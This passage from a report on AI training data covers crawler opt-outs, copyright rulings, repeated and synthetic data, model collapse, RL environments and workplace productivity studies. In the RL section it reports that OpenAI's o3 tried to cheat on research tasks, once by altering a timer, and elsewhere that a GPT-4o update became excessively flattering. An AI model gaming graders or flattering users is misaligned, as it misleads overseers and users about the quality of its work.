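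These figures overstate the loss for any one developer, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked even one organisation. In the largest C4 sources, sites holding 26% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13% for Anthropic, 10% for Google's AI crawler and 4% for Meta. Developers can also keep copies they made before a site closed. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web text, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. The blocks therefore mostly deprive developers of new text, such as recent news.

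Later counts vary with the sites that researchers choose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler in late summer 2025, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports much lower rates among 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026, with the share opting out of AI training ranging from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic.

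Many of those sites' owners probably didn't choose to opt out. The online-shop platform Shoptet, which adds the opt-out to its customers' files by default, accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Lawenda also found that lists of sites taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler are rarely listed. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher, though still low.

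These signals carry more legal weight in the EU than elsewhere. EU copyright law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect the opt-out. But according to *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt can't state a price or separate training from search, and more than a third of classified crawler requests come from crawlers that serve several purposes. A publisher that blocks such a crawler to keep its text out of training may also disappear from search results.

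So far the blocks have done little visible damage to the average quality of web data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a model to rate how educational the text was in samples of FineWeb, a large filtered set of English web pages. The share of tokens that passed the threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But the share from news outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. That small share includes much of the careful reporting on recent events.

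### Copyright and licences

Some publishers block AI developers from using their text, while others sell licences to it. OpenAI has signed licences with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, and in May 2025 the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon. Such deals give one developer text that its rivals may not get. For example, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others.

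In the US, whether developers need a licence depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Two California judges sided with AI developers in June 2025 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but he did not excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying protected works for training without permission would often be illegal, so companies would generally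 have to pay.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) stresses that the settlement doesn't release claims over future conduct, the models' outputs or books missing from its list.

If an average book has 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, the books in the settlement would hold about 60 billion tokens, and Anthropic would be paying 2.4 cents for each token. Those books would supply 0.15% of the 41 trillion tokens that the formula gives for a run of Grok 4's size. Buying all 41 trillion at the same price would cost about $1 trillion. The settlement compensated authors for piracy and is not a normal licence fee, but the estimate suggests why developers buy small amounts of good text and can't buy the web on similar terms.

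The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes (summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. The tool competed with Westlaw and returned existing passages from judgments. The court distinguished it from AI that writes new text, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases against chatbot developers. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September to find that its training is fair use, and that case is still pending.

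The ROSS ruling could still affect the price of data, because the court counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to such a market, and Chhabria called the argument circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair. If other appeals courts follow the Third Circuit in generative AI cases, every new licensing deal could help publishers argue that unlicensed training costs them money.

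Courts outside the US have also disagreed. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that a German music rights society won a case against OpenAI in November 2025. That month, the photo agency Getty Images largely lost its British case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

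Copyright is more likely to reduce the quality of the available text than its quantity. Epoch AI argues that millions of bloggers hold copyright in their posts but would struggle to prove that a developer used them, and few would sue. Newspapers and book publishers are able to prove it and to sue, and their text is among the best edited.

### Why text runs short by degrees

Training doesn't consume text, so a developer and its rivals can all reuse it. In this respect data differs from fossil fuel, to which Ilya Sutskever compared it when he spoke of "peak data". New text runs short as models grow, but developers can go on improving models for some time without it.

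Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best balanced model that 300 trillion tokens can support would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train and have a reducible loss of about 0.023. Enlarging the model on the same text could then lower the loss towards 0.011 but no further. Epoch AI estimates that matching this gain with unlimited text would take about 100 times more compute. The real gain is probably smaller, because Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for scarce text grows with model size.

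Developers can also get more out of the available text by selecting it better. *AI Index Report 2026* credits careful filtering and removal of duplicates for the results of Olmo 3.1 Think. This open model has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the two comparable on several benchmarks, but its chart for a 2025 mathematics competition shows Olmo 3 scoring 78% and Grok 4 scoring 93%.

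Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other sources of data before a shortage of text held them back, and noted that Dario Amodei had estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. However, supply varies widely between kinds of text, and some kinds are already scarce, which total figures don't show.

Small languages have much less text. About half of the million most visited sites are mainly in English, followed by Japanese and Spanish at about 6% each. A language with 0.1% of the indexed web would have about 510 billion tokens. Of these, 50 to 200 billion would be usable, at most 0.5% of what a training run of Grok 4's size needs. Models carry over much of what they learn in English to other languages, but not local facts or idiom. A single platform's default setting can also remove a noticeable part of a small language's web, as Shoptet's has in Czech and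 Slovak.

Public code is plentiful in popular programming languages and scarce in others, and Epoch AI notes that models do worse in languages with less of it. For mathematics, developers need hard problems whose answers a program can check. R1's training shows that a small number of these can improve a model a lot, but someone with expert knowledge has to write each one.

Records of people carrying out long tasks may be the scarcest kind of human-written text. People publish the finished program or report, but rarely the days of reading, failed attempts and corrections that led to it. An agent has to learn those steps, but a larger crawl of the web would add few examples.

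## Repeated, synthetic and purpose-made data

The estimate that the effective stock of text is 300 trillion tokens depends on how much a model can learn from each token. Developers can get more from each token by training on the same text several times or by having a model rewrite it. They can also make material that people rarely publish, such as practice tasks for agents. Most of these methods use extra compute or expert labour in place of the missing text.

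### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how repeating data affects loss. They compared models of equal size trained on the same total number of tokens but different amounts of unique text. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, the largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size after one pass over 178 billion. On a loss of about 2, that is a difference of 0.01, a fifth of the reduction from the first tenfold increase in compute under the Chinchilla formula.

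They summarised their results by replacing the number of training tokens in that formula with an effective number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes over a text are equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. Adding Python code to scarce English text roughly doubled the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

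In practice, too many passes make a model worse because it starts to memorise the text. Its loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on new text, which researchers call overfitting. The formula leaves this out. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, counted repeated tokens as fully useful but added a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. It grows with each extra pass, and it is greater for larger models and smaller collections of text.

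They tested the idea by applying three formulas to the same 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then training the model each formula specified.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Once a developer has passed over its text a few times, it therefore does better to spend further compute on a larger model.

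Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate more or less repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, traced the disagreement to what each study held constant. When the amount of text was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew with the model, the best number barely changed. A frontier developer that has run out of new text is working with a fixed amount, so it should expect to repeat that text less as its models grow.

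Chai and Xiong also found that a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every budget they tried. Later passes lost value quickly, especially when the model had few training tokens per parameter. Repeating one portion of the text many times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

### Preventing memorisation

Developers can make repetition more useful with regularisation, meaning techniques that hinder memorisation. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so the model mainly retains patterns that the text keeps reinforcing. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

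Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the result. But their largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text, and trained on the text eight times. Training it took about 1,100 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the recommended size.

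Training on repeated data can take too long even when there is enough compute. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that repeated training works best with much smaller batches than developers normally use, probably because small batches make each adjustment noisier and memorisation harder. With 64 sequences per batch instead of 512, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved for 20 passes over its text rather than 8. Regrouping the documents in every pass and applying weight decay to more of the model raised that to 32 passes. But smaller batches lengthen the run because of the latency wall. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens might need over 20 years to get close to its best loss. Larger batches shorten the run but lose some of the gain.

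Xu and colleagues trained models to predict each next token twice, once from the complete text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden, which made it harder to rely on memorised details. Across models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss even when weight decay was already strong. At the largest size the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each training step processes every sequence twice.

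### Whether diffusion models learn more from the same text

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Different tokens are hidden each time the diffusion model trains on a passage. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a one-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times, and it overtook an ordinary model trained with the same settings.

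Diffusion models' advantage depends on heavy repetition. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same group found that diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary ones when trained on it only once. They also predicted that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before overfitting. At six operations per parameter per token, that run would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 40 times as many parameters.

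Much of the advantage also disappears when the ordinary model is properly regularised. Xu and colleagues trained 257-million-parameter models of both kinds on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42. The comparison slightly understates the diffusion model's performance, because its figures are upper bounds on the true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary models with suitable regularisation can match diffusion models and sometimes beat them. The claim that diffusion models get three times as much from scarce text therefore holds mainly against poorly regularised ordinary models.

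### How developers generate synthetic text

A model can also rewrite existing text in new words or a new form. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) use a small model to rephrase and reformat each web page. Rephrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording and removes web clutter. Reformatting turns the page into, for example, a question with its answer.

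The small model learns to rewrite text from three rewards. One program scores the quality of the writing. Another checks that the new version stays faithful to the original, so that the rewriting model doesn't add knowledge of its own. The third estimates how much the new version would teach the model being pretrained, which directs the rewriting towards material that model hasn't yet learned. When pretraining stops improving, the system retrains the rewriting model and generates a new set of rewritten text.

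Yu and Xiong gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Rewriting that text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repeating it. The two larger models scored higher than models trained on the same amount of unique web text, perhaps because the rewritten pages were cleaner.

However, the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than the models that were trained on its rewrites. The faithfulness check limits how much of that extra knowledge enters the rewrites, but a frontier developer can't get the same advantage, because its best rewriting model was trained on much the same web text as the model it is developing. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much rewriting would help at the frontier.

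Developers already use synthetic text at scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters from the American company Arcee. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the training mix. At 12 cents per million tokens, the price in the earlier batching example, generating 8 trillion tokens would cost about $1 million. The books in Anthropic's settlement cost about 200,000 times as much per token. Even at ten times the batching price, the synthetic text would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

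Researchers are also learning which ways of making synthetic data work. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested combinations of prompts, rewriting models and source texts by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each, then used the best combination to make a 486-billion-token dataset. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) had a model rewrite each web page many times as an encyclopedia article. The articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original pages, so they probably lost some detail.

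Rewriting can't add facts that the source doesn't contain, and a model trained on a lot of synthetic text can be much better at mathematics than at recalling facts. Synthetic text made up about 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi 4, a model with 14 billion parameters, and much of it was written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Microsoft's technical report of December 2024, Phi 4 beat GPT-4o on a set of competition mathematics problems but answered only 3% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-4o. Part of the gap is due to Phi 4's size, since small models can store fewer facts.

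### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic text is that models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given sample, and a model generates a million samples. The chance that the phrase never appears is about 37%. If that happens, a new model trained only on those samples can't learn the phrase, and later generations won't recover it. Over many generations, the output concentrates on whatever was already common. Each model also introduces errors, which the next one learns as if they were correct.

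Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text. They used its output to train a second copy, used that copy's output to train a third, and so on. Performance declined over the generations, and the text drifted away from its subject. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the experiment made an unrealistic assumption, because developers keep old web data when new pages appear, so synthetic text adds to human text instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-written stories. Over several generations, the loss rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the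 earlier data.

They explained the difference with a simple linear model, in which the error that each generation adds depends on its share of the data. If new data replaces old, every generation adds a full unit of error, so 100 generations add 100 units. If data accumulates, generation i makes up 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² units. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 units however many generations follow.

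Stories written by GPT models are an odd substitute for human writing. The reply also held up less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained face generators on accumulating data, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the damage persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that it can be greater in larger models. This seems to contradict the reply. But the analysis compares a mixture with the same total amount of real data, so a synthetic example counts as harmful whenever it is worse than a real one. A developer that has already used all its real text is instead choosing between adding synthetic text and adding nothing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) confirms that accumulation can prevent collapse for well-behaved models,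 but also proves that some models collapse anyway.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic versions but should take the loss of rare material seriously. That loss would matter most for small languages and specialist subjects, where human text is already scarce and an average score over all text would barely fall.

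### How much time these methods buy

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the compute of the largest balanced run grows with the square of the available text. A method that makes the text as useful as g times as much text allows a run with g² times as much compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the method postpones the shortage by 2 ln g / ln 5 years. The table applies this formula to gains measured against models that already repeated their text.

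| Method | Gain in effective text | Largest model tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3 times | 1.4 billion parameters | 4 months |
| Rephrasing and reformatting | 3.4 to 5.2 times | 2 billion parameters | 18 to 25 months |
| Strong weight decay, larger models and averaging | about 5 times | 1.4 billion parameters | 2 years |

The delays from the three methods probably can't be added together, because all three work partly by preventing memorisation. The models are also tiny by frontier standards. Even so, if one of the larger gains held at scale, the estimated date when human text runs short would move from around 2028 to about 2030. The methods need extra compute, so they are useful only to developers with chips to spare.

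### Images, speech and users' conversations

Speech is the easiest part of the web's video to turn into text. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, a million hours yields about 11 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of what a training run of Grok 4's size needs. Transcripts add informal explanations that people seldom write down, but not much text. Images and video themselves are better suited to teaching models how objects look and move.

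Conversations with users are far more plentiful. Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about ten times the effective stock of human text. Most of that isn't usable, since it includes model output and text that agents reread, and the main providers don't train on business customers' data by default. They have more freedom to use consumers' data. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out.

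Users' reactions to a model's output may be more valuable as training data than what they write. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept each suggestion. It reported in September 2025 that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. But users also reward answers for the wrong reasons. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

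### Training on a stronger model's output

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of a better one, and this works with little data. In "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training an open 32-billion-parameter model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and nearly doubled its score on a mathematics competition. The open model had presumably learned most of the necessary mathematics in pretraining, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering.

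Distillation passes knowledge from leading developers to followers, so it can't by itself improve the leading model. It also depends on access that the leaders try to deny, as in Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax. But a leader can train a model on the output of its own models. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the combined output of eight models of the same size. It kept 83% of the improvement that the eight had achieved together, though here too the extra ability came from compute.

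### Reinforcement learning environments

Agents need practice to learn long tasks, and developers provide it through reinforcement learning environments. An environment contains a task, such as fixing a bug, and a workspace, such as a copy of the buggy software. It also includes tools for reading and editing files and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward.

As with DeepSeek's R1, the model writes nearly all the training text itself. But the tasks must be the right difficulty. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and gets 16 attempts, there is only a 15% chance of at least one success, and without a success there is nothing to strengthen. Tasks that a model always solves are equally useless, so developers have to keep replacing tasks with harder ones as models improve.

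Code and mathematics suit this method because a program can check thousands of attempts quickly and cheaply, and a wrong answer seldom passes. No such test exists for a legal memo or a business plan. Experts disagree about quality, and the real result may take months to appear. Developers can instead ask experts to write criteria and have another model mark each attempt against them. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Written criteria make judgments more consistent, but a model trained on such marks learns to satisfy the criteria and the marking model, which may differ from giving good advice.

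Even programs that check results can have gaps. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In a task that rewarded faster software, it altered the timer. Training on a task with such a gap reinforces the cheating, so someone has to inspect successful attempts as well as write the tasks.

### The market for expert work

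Recruiting companies now hire large numbers of professionals to write these tasks and criteria. Mercor, one of the largest, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That pays for about 17,600 hours a day, or about 2,200 people working full time. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts.

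The prices of whole environments are less public. People in the business told Epoch AI in early 2026 that a single task usually sold for $200 to $2,000. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. If all of it went to experts at $85 an hour, it would pay for about 12 million hours of work, or 6,000 person-years.

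A billion dollars is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The main obstacle may be a shortage of suitable people, because few specialists can write a problem that the best models fail, and the number shrinks as the models improve. Models can draft tasks and graders, but experts still have to check that the tasks make sense and that the graders reward the right thing.

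### How far the skills transfer

How much expert work developers need depends on whether practice in one field improves a model in others, and there is some evidence that it does. In "Logic-RL" (2025), Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model also improved at competition mathematics, which it hadn't practised, though from a low starting score.

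Other results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way did better than their base models with a single attempt at each problem, but that the base models solved as many problems or more when given many attempts. Nvidia researchers replied in "ProRL" (2025) that most such experiments stop too early. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some kinds of problem that its base model had never solved.

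All three experiments used tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence on whether practice at programming improves legal judgment or management. Developers pay bankers and physicians to build tasks in their own fields, which they would have little reason to do if skill at code and mathematics carried over fully. This spending is indirect evidence that transfer is partial at best and that each new profession needs new work from people who know it.

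## Whether AI does work that people will pay for

Developers who hire bankers and physicians to write training tasks expect companies to pay for the skills that models learn from those tasks. But companies also have to find and correct a model's mistakes and fit its output into the rest of the job, so even a capable model may not be worth buying.

### What makes an application fit

AI saves time when checking an answer takes much less time than producing one. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and the person does it by hand whenever the model's answer is wrong. If checking takes 15 minutes and half the answers are right, the average task takes 45 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes instead, the average is 80 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. AI breaks even when the share of right answers equals the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand, which is 25%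 in the first case and 83% in the second.

Mistakes that go unnoticed at first can cancel out the time AI saves. If 2% of answers contain one, and each takes 20 hours to fix later, they add an average of 24 minutes per task, more than the 15 minutes saved. AI therefore suits work where errors can be found quickly and with little effort. A programmer can run tests on new code within minutes, but a mistake in a contract may not surface for years.

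The task must also come up often. If a company spends 200 hours connecting a model to its files, testing it and training staff, and the model saves 15 minutes per task, the company needs 800 tasks to recover that time. Setup takes less time if the output fits into existing work. For example, a coding tool's suggestions appear in the editor the programmer already uses, and colleagues can review them like any other change.

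### How small errors add up over long tasks

Small error rates per step compound over a long task, as in the earlier 100-step example. If an agent makes a serious error in a fraction e of its steps, the probability that it completes n steps without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 50-step and 500-step tasks from the earlier comparison of an agent's bill with a wage.

| Error rate per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
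|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% |

An agent needs a tenth of the error rate to do a task ten times as long with the same reliability. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. In practice, agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. An agent that catches and repairs nine out of ten cuts its effective error rate to a tenth, which moves it down a row in the table.

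A person can also check the work in stages. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent needs about 1.65 attempts on average to finish a 500-step task, or about 825 steps. If someone checks every 50 steps and has the agent redo any faulty part, the agent needs about 525 steps. But the person then checks about ten times instead of once or twice, so checking in stages makes sense only when each check is quick.

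### How many people and companies use AI

Generative AI spread faster in its first three years than the personal computer or the internet did. Stanford HAI's 53% adoption figure comes from a US survey of people aged 18 to 64, so it isn't a global rate. Microsoft's estimates, which the same report uses to compare countries, measure adoption differently and put the US at 28.3% in late 2025, behind 23 other economies.

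In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. One team using a chatbot is enough to count. Agents were much less common, with fewer than 10% of organisations using them at scale in nearly every function. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were used most, about two thirds of organisations didn't use them at all. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering. These figures predate the much stronger agents of 2026.

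Stanford HAI also cites an estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to US consumers, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 2,000 people in early 2026 how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. Users' average answer was $125, and multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives the total.

The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. The median had more than tripled in a year but was still below the $20 a month OpenAI charges for its standard subscription. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The $172 billion is therefore good evidence that people find AI useful, but it is a poor guide to what developers could charge them.

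### Gains on single tasks

Early workplace trials found clear but moderate productivity gains. In a study cited by Stanford HAI, customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14–15% more issues per hour, and the least experienced improved by 30–35%.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those developers completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

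Gains of this size on some tasks add little to an economy's total output at first. If AI makes people 25% more productive at tasks that take up 5% of all working time, output rises by only about 1%.

### The claim that 95% of companies get no return

The most quoted evidence against AI in business is "The GenAI Divide", an August 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. According to the report, 95% of organisations were getting no return on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. The group reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected survey answers from 153 senior managers at conferences.

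In the report, about 60% of the organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked and lasting effect. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. Newspapers often reported the other 95% as the failure rate for pilots, but that figure includes the 80% that never ran one.

The figure also leaves out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of the organisations had deployed. The sample was small and not random, and a company that hasn't measured a return may still have one. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of product the report recommended. The report is reasonable evidence that custom tools were hard to introduce in 2025, but its figure is a poor estimate of how often AI produces a return.

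Larger surveys suggest small gains rather than general failure. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Stanford HAI, surveyed 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Most of their companies used AI, but the executives reported hardly any effect on productivity so far and expected it to rise by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not know the true effect, but they decide whether to renew AI contracts.

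A study of 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, and by more in firms that spent on staff training. Most of that period predates capable language models, so the study covers mainly older kinds of AI.

National statistics are even harder to interpret. US labour productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson thinks this may be the start of a J-curve, in which companies first bear the cost of reorganising and only later see the gains. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group of economic forecasters, estimated that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. Its measure counts capital as well as labour as an input, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 economy-wide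 signs of transformation by AI and, as of May 2026, found no evidence of it in seven.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and after finishing they still believed it had, by about 20%. This casts doubt on surveys that rely on people's own estimates of time saved.

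The result is consistent with the time it takes to check a model's work. The developers knew their code well and could write a change quickly, but they had to read and correct what the model wrote. The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with the tools of that time.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero and extend to 9% more time.

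The second trial probably underestimates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with it and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect.

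METR cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so their hours are hard to count. METR concludes that the true effect was probably larger than the raw numbers show, but treats those numbers as very weak evidence of its size. METR nevertheless says in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially.

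### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

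Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with co-workers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose about 12% when developers first used the tools, and most of the remaining gain came as they used them more. Two stricter methods gave smaller, statistically weak gains of about 14% and 18%, although He and colleagues argue that these understate an effect that grows over time.

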